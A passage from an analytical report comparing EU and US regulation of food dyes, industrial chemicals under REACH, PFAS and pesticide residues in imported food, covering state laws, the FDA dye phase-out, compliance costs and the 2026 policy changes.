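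The FDA reviewed the evidence, including the same trial, and held a public hearing, then concluded that no further action was warranted, according to Weiss (2011), *Synthetic Food Colors and Neurobehavioral Hazards*. Its outside advisers voted 8 to 6 against a warning label. American regulators also had reason to doubt that the results applied to the US market, because carmoisine, Ponceau 4R and quinoline yellow were already illegal in American food.

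### Two recipes for the same product

The EU still allowed the six dyes, but few companies wanted to sell children's food with that warning on the packet. Many switched to plant-based colours in Europe and kept the synthetic dyes in the United States. Kellogg's, for example, coloured its strawberry Nutri-Grain bars with beetroot, annatto and paprika in Britain and with Red 40, Yellow 6 and Blue 1 in America.

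Colour is one of the easiest parts of a food to vary between markets. Large companies often have separate factories for Europe and North America anyway, so a second recipe costs little. Bradford's theory predicts no de facto Brussels effect in this situation. Separate recipes also suited American producers, who could comply in Europe and keep using cheaper, brighter dyes at home. The United States took the EU's rules on beef and GM crops to WTO panels, but not its rules on additives.

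American companies that tried to give up dyes on their own found it difficult, and their voluntary restrictions lasted only as long as they thought these were good for sales. General Mills removed artificial colours from Trix cereal in 2016, then brought the old version back in 2017 because customers missed the bright colours. Mars promised in 2016 to remove dyes from all its products but backed out, and it still used them in 52% of its products in 2020, according to the CSPI, an American consumer group that campaigns against dyes.

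### The American states act

In October 2023 California banned brominated vegetable oil, potassium bromate, Red No. 3 and the preservative propylparaben from food, starting in January 2027. The first version of the bill would also have banned titanium dioxide, but legislators removed it. A second law, passed in 2024, bans six other dyes in California's school food from the end of 2027.

West Virginia went further, passing a law in 2025 to ban seven dyes from all food sold in the state from 2028, although a federal judge blocked enforcement of part of it that December. By November 2026, more than a dozen states restricted some food chemicals, according to *States Restrict Food Chemicals. A Draft Bill Would Block Them* (2026), published by the campaign site Save US Farms.

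A company can make one recipe for Europe and another for America much more easily than it can keep a separate one for California, because food moves between American states through the same warehouses and without border checks. A ban in a large state can therefore change what a company sells nationwide, which the EU's label had not done.

This also gives the industry a reason to fight state laws. New York's legislature passed a bill that would have banned three additives and made companies disclose the ingredients they had declared GRAS. The Assembly passed it 106 to 32, but businesses and labour unions opposed it, as the Post-Journal's *Lobbyists mount push against Food Safety, Chemical Disclosure bill* (2026) reported. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill in November 2026. The headline of CSPI's *This Thanksgiving, Big Food thankful for vetoed food safety law* (2026) presented the veto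 as a win for large food companies.

Congress could override all the state laws at once. Two researchers at Harvard Law School's food policy clinic read a draft bill called the FRESH Act as displacing state rules on the use, labelling, sale and marketing of food, even where no federal rule exists to replace them. Their reading is cited in *Publisher's Platform* (Marler, 2026), an opinion piece by a food safety lawyer who opposes the bill. Marler contrasts it with a 1990 law on nutrition labels, which displaced only the kinds of state rule that it named. *Food industry lines up behind House bill to deflect RFK Jr* (Chu, 2026) reported in June that manufacturers of ultraprocessed food were lobbying for a draft House bill to limit new regulations. The override was still a draft in early November.

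In 2016 Congress overruled Vermont's GMO labelling law. An American state can lose a restriction because the federal government overrules it, which no foreign government can do to the EU.

### The federal dye phase-out

In April 2025 the FDA and the health department announced that they would work with industry to remove six dyes from American food by the end of 2026: Red 40, Yellow 5, Yellow 6, Blue 1, Blue 2 and Green 3. Kennedy said at the press conference that this was an "understanding" with companies and not a ban, according to CSPI's *FDA's 'plan' to remove food dyes*.

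The target has since slipped by a year. In late November 2026, the FDA's *Tracking Food Industry Pledges to Remove Petroleum Based Food Dyes* gave it as the end of 2027, and some pledges run into 2028. The agency had marked 12 of the list's 32 entries as complete, up from four of 23 early in the year.

A company can be listed as "complete" while still selling dyed products. Mars received that label for offering versions of some sweets without the dyes, and PepsiCo for launching undyed Cheetos and Doritos. PepsiCo plans to keep selling the dyed versions too, according to The Food Institute's *The Latest in the War on Food Dyes*. Other companies have made larger changes. BakeryandSnacks' *FDA tracks progress as brands ditch artificial colors* (2026) reported that Nestlé's American business and Campbell's both said in mid-2026 that they had finished removing the dyes, and that the cereal maker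 WK Kellogg said it was a year ahead of schedule.

Limited supply may slow the rest of the American switch to natural colours. The switch could raise demand for them by up to 500%, according to Hyslop (2026) in *Big Food's colour promises are colliding with supply chain reality*.

The FDA has used its legal powers mainly where it met no resistance. In July 2026 it revoked the approval of Orange B, a dye for sausage casings, and proposed to do the same for Citrus Red 2, which colours orange peel. The FDA (2026) said it acted in both cases because the industry had abandoned the dye. The six common dyes remain legal under federal law, so a company that has removed them can put them back, as General Mills did with Trix.

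### Did European rules cause the American changes?

American officials used Europe as an argument. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's 2023 law, he attached a bag of Skittles from the EU to his message as proof that manufacturers could meet stricter rules. Marty Makary, then head of the FDA, asked companies in April 2025 to use natural ingredients "as they already do in Europe and Canada".

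The timing doesn't suggest that EU rules directly caused the American ones. The EU's warning label had been in force for 13 years before California acted, and the FDA had considered the same trial and rejected a label. In the meantime, American politics changed more than European law did. State legislators took up the issue, and in 2025 Kennedy became health secretary with food additives among his main concerns. The federal bans on brominated vegetable oil and Red No. 3 rested on animal studies and American law, and the FDA could have reached the same decisions even if the EU had never regulated either substance.

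The American and European lists of restricted additives also differ. Five of the six dyes in the federal phase-out are legal in the EU, three of them with the warning label, while Green 3 is not. If companies keep their pledges, American food will contain less synthetic dye than EU law allows. Titanium dioxide, which the EU banned, is missing from both California's law and the FDA's phase-out, as CSPI's *Synthetic dyes corporate commitment tracker* points out. Officials seem to have copied what European shops sell more than what European law requires.

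Even so, the European recipes probably mattered. A company already selling its cereal without Red 40 in Britain could not easily argue that this was impossible, and making the European versions had given manufacturers years of practice with natural colours. On this view, the separate recipes that kept the EU's rules from spreading in 2010 later helped American campaigners, but only once there was a political movement to use them.

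Texas has come closest to writing European rules into American law. A 2025 statute requires foods containing any of 44 ingredients to carry a warning saying that authorities in Australia, Canada, the EU or Britain do not recommend them for human consumption. The requirement applies to labels that companies develop from 2027, and industry groups have challenged it in court. The list includes Red 40 and Yellow 5, which are legal in the EU.

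## Chemicals under REACH

Food additives and pesticides have their own EU laws. Most other chemicals on the European market, from solvents to flame retardants, come under REACH, a 2006 regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals. The American government and chemical industry campaigned against it for years before the EU adopted it. REACH is still in force, but in April 2026 the Commission abandoned a revision it had originally promised as a way to strengthen the law.

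### What a company must do to sell a chemical

Before REACH, EU law required companies to test a substance that came onto the market after September 1981 once they sold 10 kilograms of it a year, but it let about 100,000 older substances stay on sale without new tests. Manufacturers therefore had a reason to keep using old substances that nobody had studied much.

REACH put both groups under one rule, "no data, no market". Anyone who makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). They have to gather information on its properties for a central database (Ranger, 2026, *EU REACH regulation*). Older substances had three registration deadlines between 2010 and 2018, with the most dangerous and those sold in the largest volumes due first. By the last deadline, 13,620 companies had registered 21,551 substances.

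Suppose a German company develops an additive that makes paint dry faster. It must give ECHA more information each time its output crosses a threshold. The table shows the 2008 fees for a company registering alone. The Commission has since raised them.

| Tonnes a year | Main information added at this level | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | No registration | None |
| 1–10 | Physical properties, skin and eye irritation, mutations in bacteria, toxicity to water fleas and algae | €1,600 |
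| 10–100 | 28-day study in rats, screening test for effects on reproduction, toxicity to fish, report on safe use | €4,300 |
| 100–1,000 | 90-day study in rats, effects on the unborn, long-term toxicity to aquatic life | €11,500 |
| Over 1,000 | Full reproduction study, effects on the unborn in a second species, long-term tests on soil life | €31,000 |

The tests cost far more than the fees. In a 2007 survey of laboratories, the economist Manfred Fleischer found average prices of about €50,000 for a 28-day study and €330,000 for a reproduction study over two generations. If the company sells 12 tonnes of its additive a year at €5 a kilogram, its annual sales are €60,000, and the 28-day study costs most of that. At 1,000 tonnes, annual sales are €5 million, and the reproduction study costs less than 7% of that. The burden is therefore heaviest for products just above a threshold. Companies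 that sell the same substance must share animal studies, which lowers the cost for each.

ECHA can register a substance without judging it safe. The agency must check at least 20% of dossiers, up from 5% originally. German government scientists found that many dossiers for high-volume chemicals lacked required data. Companies had generally kept selling those chemicals while the data were missing.

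The EU can control a dangerous substance through authorisation or restriction. ECHA keeps a list of about 250 "substances of very high concern", and the Commission has made 59 entries subject to authorisation. After a set date, companies may use these only with permission for a specific purpose and period. A restriction bans or limits a substance and can cover imported finished goods.

Authorisation does not cover imported goods, so it can cause leakage. A European factory needs permission to plate a tap using hexavalent chromium, which causes cancer in workers. A factory in China can plate the tap without that permission and sell it in Europe, because the finished plating contains no hexavalent chromium. From February 2015, European manufacturers needed permission to use DEHP, a plastic softener that can harm fertility, but most imported plastic goods could still contain it until a restriction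 took effect in July 2020.

### The American law

Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the government had to find the evidence of a chemical's risks. The act let about 62,000 chemicals already in use stay on the market. A company with a new chemical had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before making it, but did not have to run safety tests. To demand tests, the EPA generally had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, which is hard to do without tests. By 2005, the EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000, according to Congress's audit office.

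The EPA's attempt to ban asbestos exposed a second weakness. In 1989, after ten years of work, the agency banned nearly all asbestos products. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 a federal appeals court struck down most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The act required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" measure that would give enough protection, and the court held that the agency had gone almost straight to a ban without properly weighing the options in between. It also held that some of the bans cost too much for each life saved, noting that by the EPA's estimate, banning asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings would prevent fewer than half as many deaths over 13 years as swallowed toothpicks would cause.

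The EPA did not try to ban another existing chemical under this part of the act for about 25 years. The EU banned asbestos from 2005. Canada, then a large asbestos exporter, had already challenged France's national ban at the WTO and lost in 2001, so the EU had less reason to fear a trade dispute than it had over hormones.

Congress reformed the American act in 2016 with support from both parties and the chemical industry, which wanted one federal law in place of a growing number of state rules. The reform removed the "least burdensome" test and required the EPA to judge risks without considering cost and to decide on each new chemical before it is sold. In March 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that American companies still imported, 35 years after its first attempt. But the United States still does not require a minimum set of tests for every chemical, and the EPA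 has to work through existing chemicals in small batches.

### The campaign against REACH

American officials began lobbying against REACH well before there was a bill. A 2004 report by Democratic congressional staff for Representative Henry Waxman traced the campaign through internal documents. In 2002 the State Department, drawing heavily on points supplied by the chemical industry, told American diplomats in Europe to argue that the plan would be costly, unworkable and a barrier to trade. In June 2006, a few months before the final vote, the missions of the United States and 12 other countries, including Japan, India and Brazil, jointly asked the EU to reconsider.

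European companies and governments wanted many of the same changes as the US government. In September 2003 the leaders of Britain, France and Germany wrote to the Commission's president, urging him not to damage the chemical industry's competitiveness. Germany had the largest chemical industry in the EU, so its objections probably had more influence than those of the US.

The Commission had published a draft in May 2003 and narrowed it considerably by October. It dropped registration for polymers (the long molecules that make up plastics), required safety reports only for substances above 10 tonnes, and eased the duties of companies that use chemicals made by others. These changes cut the Commission's estimate of direct costs by 82%, from €12.6 billion to €2.3 billion. Parliament and the national governments later reduced the tests for many older substances sold in quantities of 1 to 10 tonnes.

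The main principles survived. Companies must still supply the data, the law covers old chemicals as well as new ones, and importers have the same duties as European producers. The United States complained repeatedly in a WTO committee but never brought a formal case against REACH. Lobbyists achieved more before adoption, when they needed only to change a draft, than foreign governments have since. Outside pressure therefore narrowed the law before it was adopted, an effect that a record beginning in 2006 leaves out.

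### Forecasts and actual costs

Industry groups had forecast heavy job losses. Arthur D. Little, a consultancy working for the main German industry federation, estimated in 2002 that Germany could lose up to 2.35 million jobs because of the reform. That was about five times the German chemical industry's workforce, because the consultancy assumed that losses would spread to car makers and other customers. A study for the French chemical industry predicted up to 670,000 lost jobs in France.

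The economists Frank Ackerman and Rachel Massey (2004) argued that these models turned small increases in cost into implausibly large losses of output. They estimated REACH's direct cost at €3.5 billion over 11 years, about 0.06% of the industry's sales.

Registration cost more than the Commission had expected. A 2012 evaluation for the Commission put the cost of the first deadline at about €2.1 billion, nearly as much as the €2.3 billion it had forecast for the whole 11 years. But €2.1 billion was only about 0.4% of the industry's sales in 2010, and the German chemical industry still employed more than 450,000 people two decades after the forecast. A later Commission study estimated that all EU laws together cost chemical companies about 2% of turnover a year between 2004 and 2014. Chemicals laws, including REACH, accounted for roughly 30% of that, or 0.6% of turnover. Some producers of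 small-volume substances undoubtedly paid much more, relative to their sales.

The benefits are less certain. In 2003 the Commission suggested that better health might be worth €50 billion over 30 years, but it got this figure by assuming that REACH would prevent a tenth of the disease caused by chemicals. In 2021 ECHA estimated that the restrictions proposed over the previous five years would bring benefits of at least €2.1 billion a year, about four times their cost. These benefits were also mostly predictions, and nobody has measured how much illness REACH as a whole has prevented.

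### Laws and companies abroad

REACH has influenced foreign law more than the EU's rules on beef or GM crops have. South Korea passed a similar act, known as K-REACH, in 2013, and Turkey adopted a close copy in 2017. Taiwan introduced compulsory registration of chemicals, and Britain kept REACH as national law when it left the EU.

Korea also had domestic reasons for copying REACH. Its legislators were responding partly to the deaths of many people who had inhaled a disinfectant used in household humidifiers. But REACH gave them a ready-made system, and Korean exporters had already collected much of the data it required so that they could sell in Europe.

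Some countries that copied REACH have since weakened their versions. In 2025 South Korea raised the threshold for registering a new substance from 100 kilograms to one tonne. Turkey replaced its 2023 registration deadline with three deadlines between 2026 and 2030, and Britain has repeatedly postponed its registration deadlines.

Information from REACH has spread further than the law. ECHA publishes summaries of the test results, and American regulators have used them in reviews under the 2016 reform. The legal scholar Joanne Scott predicted in 2009 that American states and campaigners would use European data to press for tighter rules at home. But companies usually own the full studies. When Britain set up its own system, the government estimated that companies might have to spend about £2 billion registering again, mostly to get access to data they had already used or paid to use in the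 EU.

Evidence that companies have changed their products worldwide is patchier. Registration requires data on a chemical but no change to it, so only authorisations and restrictions give companies a reason to reformulate. Even then, whether they reformulate worldwide depends on how easily they can make different versions for different markets. After a separate EU law restricted lead in electronics from 2006, many manufacturers changed their designs worldwide, because they sell the same devices everywhere and buy parts from the same suppliers. Use of the softener DEHP is easier to vary by market, and Asian factories kept using large amounts after European ones had mostly switched to other softeners.

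The American company 3M announced in 2022 that it would stop making PFAS, a large family of persistent chemicals, worldwide by the end of 2025. It cited tightening regulation, including Europe's, but the American lawsuits it faced over polluted drinking water might have been reason enough on their own. In 2023 it agreed to pay at least $10.3 billion to settle claims by water suppliers.

EU restrictions have also spread through treaties. The EU restricted PFOA, one of the best-studied PFAS, under REACH in 2017. It also proposed adding PFOA to the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on persistent pollutants, and the treaty's members agreed in 2019 to a global ban with exemptions. The United States has signed the treaty but never ratified it.

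### Why chemical production is leaving Europe

Europe's share of world chemical sales fell from about 27% in 2003 to 13% in 2023, according to the industry association Cefic. The American share also roughly halved over that period, even though the United States had no law like REACH. Chinese production grew so fast that nearly every older producer lost share. European sales still rose in money terms.

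Actual closures are more recent. In 2023 and 2024, companies announced they would close more than 11 million tonnes of European capacity, much of it in basic chemicals such as ethylene. Plants that make these chemicals use oil or gas as both fuel and raw material. European gas cost about five times as much as American gas in 2024, after Russia had cut off most of its pipeline supply. Producers had paid for their main REACH registrations by 2018, so that spending does little to explain closures five years later.

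Like the hormone ban, the duty to register applies to imports, so it handicaps European producers mainly in export markets. A German factory has to register a substance even if it exports every tonne to Brazil, where an American competitor can sell the same substance without registering it in the EU.

REACH is most likely to have caused relocation in businesses such as chrome plating, where companies need permission to do the work in the EU but not to import the finished product. Producers of speciality chemicals may also have dropped products whose sales could not cover the cost of testing. Nobody has measured a leakage rate for either group. Most of the lost tonnage is in basic chemicals, where energy prices and new Asian capacity explain the decline much better than REACH does.

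### The abandoned revision

In October 2020, the Commission promised to revise REACH as part of a strategy to reduce exposure to harmful chemicals. The plans included registration for polymers and faster bans on the most dangerous substances in consumer products. By May 2025, the industry commissioner, Stéphane Séjourné, said the priorities were speed and simplification, with fewer individual authorisations and more general restrictions, according to Agence Europe's *Revision of REACH regulation will be guided by "speeding up procedures"*. The shift from authorisations to restrictions could have closed some of the gap between European factories and importers.

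The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal quality control body, rejected a draft on 26 September 2025. The next month, the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told ministers that she had no timetable for a new version, according to Agence Europe's *Member States call on European Commission to review REACH regulation*. On 27 April 2026 she told Parliament that the Commission would not propose one.

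Roswall said that companies needed legal certainty. She also mentioned high energy costs and competition from Asia, according to The Daily Tribune's *EU drops plans to revise chemical rules*. The article adds that right-wing gains in the 2024 European elections and pressure from the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had made stricter rules harder to pass. Chemical companies welcomed the decision. Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* cites the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which counted 93 Commission meetings with industry and 14 with civil society. However, the number of meetings is a poor measure of what they achieved.

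REACH probably did little to cause the chemical industry's decline, but the decline made REACH politically harder to strengthen. Competitive pressure can therefore affect a restriction that contributes little to that pressure, as long as an industry in trouble for other reasons can ask for relief.

The Commission can still amend the technical annexes without proposing a new law. National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) suggests that the Commission will not pursue polymer registration or changes to the authorisation procedure, but could still ask for more data on substances sold in small quantities. The Commission also plans to do more on enforcement, according to CDX's *No REACH Revision for Now* (2026).

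Dropping the revision has not weakened any duty in the existing law, so it isn't erosion in itself. It may even have protected REACH, because a revision would have had to go through a Parliament more sympathetic to deregulation than the one that sat in 2020, and opponents could have used the chance to remove parts of the regulation. But known gaps will stay open. For example, companies will continue to sell polymers without registering them.

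Other chemicals laws have weakened slightly. In July 2025 the Commission proposed a package to simplify rules on labelling, cosmetics and fertilisers. It is one of a series of "omnibus" laws, another of which delays parts of the AI Act. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on the chemicals package in June 2026 and hoped to have it in force by the end of the year, according to EUbusiness' *EU reaches deal to simplify rules for the chemicals sector* (2026).

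The deal delays new labelling rules until 1 January 2030, according to The Brussels Times' *EU updates chemical, cosmetics rules with tighter safety measures*. Legislators adopted those rules in 2024, and many were due to apply from July 2026. The deal also removes compulsory font sizes for labels on chemicals shipped between businesses. But the negotiators required companies to withdraw cosmetics containing banned carcinogens and similar substances faster than the Commission had proposed, according to the European Parliament's *Chemicals*. They also kept the duty to register certain particularly harmful substances under REACH, PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Council and Parliament strike deal to simplify requirements for chemical products* reported.

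The EU has continued to add restrictions under REACH. The Commission counted 11 adopted since 2022 and six more in the final stages, according to EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026). They include limits on microplastics and on PFAS in firefighting foam. Some plans have become narrower. The 2026 roadmap replaces a broad entry on PVC and its additives with follow-up work on specific groups of substances, according to Szombathy's *Updated REACH Restrictions Roadmap brings Regulatory Clarity for PVC in Europe* (2026).

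### The PFAS restriction

The largest pending restriction concerns PFAS, which manufacturers use in products from rain jackets to semiconductors because they resist heat, water and grease. The same stability keeps them in soil and water for decades. Studies have linked some of them to cancer and infertility. *EU failing to protect consumers from 'forever chemicals'* (Huppe, 2026) cites an estimate that PFAS cost European healthcare between €52 billion and €84 billion a year.

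REACH has worked badly for PFAS. The EU was among the first jurisdictions to restrict any of them, but a restriction takes five years on average, and companies often replace a banned PFAS with another, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026). The auditors found that REACH's "no data, no market" rule remains largely theoretical for PFAS, because regulators still lack the information to judge the dangers of most of them. With more than 1,400 PFAS in use, regulators cannot realistically deal with them one at a time.

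In January 2023 Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden proposed restricting the whole PFAS family at once. CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations* puts the number of substances at around 14,000. ECHA's risk committee backed the proposal in March 2026 and recommended requiring companies with exemptions to limit and report their emissions. The agency's economic committee, which had also supported targeted exemptions, adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026. Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction* notes that this was almost five and a half years after the formal process began. The legislation is expected in early 2027, according to Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026), and national governments will have to vote on it.

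The law is tightening slowly, and the delay has not made any banned PFAS legal again. Much of the delay comes from the number of substances and uses involved. One drawback is that, according to the auditors, nobody has started another EU restriction on PFAS since the five countries made their proposal. Meanwhile, some countries have acted alone. France banned PFAS in cosmetics and most clothing from January 2026, with exceptions such as protective gear. Separate national bans may push the other governments towards a common rule, as they did with GM crops.

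Enforcement is a weaker point. A third of the 27 member states told the auditors that they had made no targeted checks between 2020 and 2025 on whether companies were obeying existing PFAS restrictions. Enforcement may have eroded, but the auditors' figures do not show whether checks have become rarer or were never made.

Exemptions will determine much of what the new restriction achieves. The 2023 proposal gave companies 18 months to stop most uses of PFAS and allowed some uses to continue for a further five or 12 years. If the EU adopted those periods in 2027, some uses could continue until about 2040. The authorities have since considered letting some industries keep using PFAS indefinitely if they control their emissions. That might be reasonable for a semiconductor plant that can capture its waste, but emission controls at factories would do less about products that release PFAS after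 the manufacturer has sold them.

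## Pesticide bans and imported food

EU law bars European farmers from using many pesticides that farmers in Brazil or the United States still spray. But it allows imports of food grown with some of those pesticides, and it allows European factories to keep exporting them. In December 2025 the Commission proposed to apply the same restrictions to imported food, and its researchers have since estimated the cost.

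### How the EU refuses a pesticide

Under a 2009 regulation, a company must first get EU approval for the active substance, the ingredient that kills the pest. National authorities then authorise the products that contain it. Most approvals last 10 to 15 years, after which the company has to apply again.

The EU refuses some substances because of their hazard, meaning the harm they can do at some dose. Risk also depends on how much people take in. If a fungicide can damage fertility at high doses, American regulators ask how much of it reaches farm workers and shoppers, and they may allow it with protective clothing and a waiting period before harvest. EU law generally rules it out, with narrow exceptions such as uses that involve almost no human contact. EU law treats most substances that cause cancer or mutations, disrupt hormones, or persist and build up in living things the same way.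 The EU banned mancozeb, a fungicide common on potatoes and bananas, on these grounds at the end of 2020, but American growers may still use it.

A pesticide can lack EU approval without regulators having found it dangerous. Between 1993 and 2009 the EU reviewed about 1,000 older substances and approved roughly a quarter. About two-thirds were dropped because companies withdrew them or never sent in a complete dossier, often for products that earned too little to justify the studies. Only about 70 failed the review itself. National governments can also let farmers use an unapproved product for up to 120 days in an emergency, and often have.

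### Residues in imports

A 2005 EU law sets a maximum residue level for each pesticide in each food, whether European or imported. Regulators use field trials to measure how much residue remains after correct use, then check that people who eat a lot of the food would stay below the safe dose. Suppose the safe daily dose is 0.02 milligrams per kilogram of body weight and the limit for mangoes is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram. A 60-kilogram adult could safely take in 1.2 milligrams every day for life, the amount in 2.4 kilograms of mangoes with residue at the limit.

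The EU can ban its farmers from using a pesticide and still judge a trace of it in an imported mango harmless. Residue limits for banned pesticides do not automatically fall to the default of 0.01 milligrams per kilogram, and the EU often keeps higher limits to accommodate trade, according to *The return of EU-banned pesticides* by PAN Europe, which campaigns against pesticides. The Veblen Institute (2026), a French think tank that favours stricter import rules, counted 46 pesticides that are banned or no longer permitted in the EU but still allowed there as residues in at least one imported product.

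The risk to European shoppers seems small. EFSA's *Pesticide residues in food* drew on more than 125,000 samples and described the risk to health as low. However, imported food failed checks at three times the rate of EU-grown food, according to E&E News' *Pesticide breaches growing on imported crops*. The European Commission gave results for 39,433 samples from import controls in a June 2026 letter that the campaign group Foodwatch published. About 38% had no measurable residue, 56% had residues within the limits and 5.5% exceeded them. These figures cover all pesticides, including those that European farmers use, so they do not show how much imported food contains banned ones.

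Farm workers and wildlife in the exporting countries are more exposed, and the EU's ban does little for them. It could make things worse by moving production to places with weaker rules, a danger that the EU Tax Observatory's *Aligning Competitiveness and Sustainability* (2025) raises. Nobody has published a rate for this leakage. The effect must be close to zero for coffee, bananas and soy, which Europe would import with or without its bans. It is more plausible for cherries or rapeseed, where a European grower who loses a good insecticide may lose sales to a foreign grower who can still use it.

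### Exports from European factories

European factories may keep making a pesticide for export after the EU bans its use. The exporter must file a notice, which the European Chemicals Agency sends to the importing country's government. The Swiss campaign group Public Eye and Unearthed, a journalism unit run by Greenpeace, obtained hundreds of these notices. According to Public Eye's *Sharp rise in EU export trade in banned pesticides*, the volume of these exports rose from 81,000 tonnes in 2018 to almost 122,000 tonnes in 2024. Excluding Britain, the largest exporter before it left the EU, the total more than doubled.

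The 2024 notices covered 75 banned chemicals, almost twice as many as in 2018. More than half the volume was for low- and middle-income countries such as Brazil, Vietnam, Morocco and Ecuador, according to Foodservice Footprint's *Pesticide problem persists despite bans* (2025). Unearthed's *EU banned pesticide trade expands despite promises* (2025) reported that companies planned to send more than 8,500 tonnes of mancozeb products alone to 59 countries. It quoted Kara Mackay, a South African campaigner with the Women on Farms Project, who called the trade a "blatant, obvious double standard".

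The rise overstates how much the trade has grown. Mancozeb was still legal in Europe in 2018, so the 2018 total excluded exports of it. Those exports would have added thousands of tonnes to the 2024 total even if factories had shipped the same amount in both years. Companies may also ship more or less than they notify, as Unearthed's *Interactive map* (2025) acknowledges. Only extra exports, sent abroad because the home market had closed, would count as leakage.

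France has prohibited the production and export of banned pesticides since January 2022. But the ban covered only finished products, not pure active ingredients, and the authorities still approved exports of several thousand tonnes that year. Belgium later adopted a narrower ban. Germany's government announced one in 2022 but lost office in 2025 without adopting it. The Commission promised in 2020 to end the practice across the EU and planned to propose a law by the end of 2023, but progress has halted, according to Human Rights Watch's *The EU's Double Standard on Toxic Pesticides* (2025).

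An EU-wide export ban would end European companies' part in the trade, but it might not prevent much of the harm. Chinese and Indian manufacturers make many of the same products, whose patents expired long ago, and customers could buy from them instead. The ban would be more effective against newer or specialised products that only a European company makes.

### Farmers ask for equal rules

The bans leave European farmers with smaller harvests and more expensive substitutes, while their foreign competitors face neither. Farmers have pressed the EU to weaken its plans, and in February 2024, after weeks of tractor protests, the Commission withdrew a proposal to halve the use and risk of pesticides by 2030. But they have also asked the EU to apply its rules to imports. France made this a priority when it chaired the Council in early 2022, and the European Commission (2022) reported on how it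 might be done. Matthews (2022) describes the French initiative in a study of the effects on developing countries. Competition can thus lead producers to demand a wider restriction as well as a weaker one, as it did with hormones in beef.

In January 2026, during farmers' protests against the EU's trade deal with the South American bloc Mercosur, France suspended imports of various foods containing residues of five banned pesticides. It asked for an EU-wide measure, but 16 governments opposed this and six, including France, supported it. The Commission said EFSA considered most of the existing limits safe, according to INC's *EU* (2026), a bulletin for the nut and dried fruit trade.

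The Commission was already preparing to lower the limits for three of the five, the fungicides carbendazim, benomyl and thiophanate-methyl, and governments endorsed that plan in the spring. The new limits are 0.01 milligrams per kilogram for fresh fruit and vegetables and 0.05 for tea, coffee and spices, according to Freyr Solutions' *EU lowers MRLs for benomyl, carbendazim and thiophanate-methyl* (2026). Food businesses have six months to adapt. In April 2026, without waiting for the EU, Poland adopted its own 12-month limits for the same three substances and the weedkiller glufosinate, according to Freyr Solutions' *Poland establishes temporary stricter pesticide residue limits for certain foods* (2026). The Commission had planned the EU change before France or Poland acted, though they may have sped it up.

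### The Food and Feed Omnibus

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed a more general rule as part of its Food and Feed Omnibus package, or Omnibus X. The rule would allow the EU to lower the residue limits for the most hazardous banned pesticides to the limit of quantification, which officials call "technical zero". The Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) defines this as the lowest concentration that laboratories can reliably measure.

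Inspectors could enforce such a limit by testing the food, which they cannot do for many gene-edited plants. But a clean sample does not prove that the farmer avoided the pesticide, because a weedkiller sprayed months before harvest may leave nothing to measure. The rule would therefore keep residues out of Europe more reliably than it would end the use of these pesticides abroad.

The same package would relax the rules for farmers inside the EU. *X Marks The Spot* (Thin, 2026) describes a webinar where Martin Dermine, who runs PAN Europe, objected that most active substances would get unlimited approval instead of periodic reassessment, that governments could cite economic reasons for using some banned substances, and that farmers with no alternative could keep using a pesticide for up to three years after it proved highly toxic. The Commission argues that routine renewals take up a great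 deal of expert time without making anyone safer, and that it can still review a substance when new evidence appears. That may be true for well-studied substances, but for others the renewal date forces the company to produce new evidence. Without that deadline, regulators would have to find the problem themselves.

### What zero residues might cost

The Commission asked its in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre, to study the economic effects. It published the results on 11 August 2026. Marchis (2026) summarised them for the US Department of Agriculture in *EU Report Outlines How Food and Feed Omnibus Could Cause EU Agricultural*. The researchers identified 18 substances, including mancozeb and glufosinate, that the change could affect in 235 commodities from 86 countries.

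The study used CAPRI, a model of world farming that finds the prices at which supply and demand balance in each market, while treating the rest of the economy as fixed. It simulated 2040 under three scenarios that differ in how foreign growers respond.

If European inspectors find one of the 18 substances in 10% of a country's lemon samples and nobody adapts, the EU blocks all of that country's lemons, including those from growers who never used the substance. In the other two scenarios, growers switch to another pesticide when that is more profitable than losing European sales. In the cheaper of the two, switching adds 5% to the cost of the affected 10% of the crop, so average costs rise by 0.5%. Exports from growers who don't switch fall by 10%.

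The costlier version assumes that switching adds 20% to costs. It also assumes that growers use the pesticides more widely than the tests suggest. It starts from a minimum of 20% for each substance and adds five percentage points for each one detected or authorised. 25% of the lemons would then count as affected, and average costs would rise by 5%.

| | No adaptation | Costlier adaptation | Cheaper adaptation |
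|---|---|---|---|
| Added cost for growers who switch (lemon example) | Nobody switches | 5% | 0.5% |
| Change in EU agricultural imports | −41% | −8% | −0.4% |
| Largest price rises in the EU | Coffee 332%, soybean cake 105%, citrus 85% | Table grapes 6.5%, coffee 6%, citrus 5.6% | All under 1% |

The 41% figure therefore depends on foreign growers changing nothing, and on the EU blocking a country's entire crop if some of its growers use the pesticide. In that scenario coffee would cost more than four times as much in Europe, and growers seem unlikely to give up that price for years to keep using one fungicide. The researchers call the scenarios plausible extremes, not forecasts. They suggest that the first might resemble the period just after a sudden change, and the others the period after growers have had time to adjust. The study leaves out any transition period, which would reduce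 the initial shock.

The low estimates have weaknesses too. The 0.4% scenario ignores any pesticide that European tests have not detected, even if farmers use it. In a closer look at one fungicide, cyproconazole, the researchers found that switching to EU-approved products could raise production costs by 20–40%. The costlier scenario assumes an increase of at most 20%, although the substitutes might control disease better and so offset some of the increase. If the EU acted on all 18 substances at once, an import loss nearer 8% than 0.4% seems more likely, but the true figure depends on details of pesticide use that nobody has collected.

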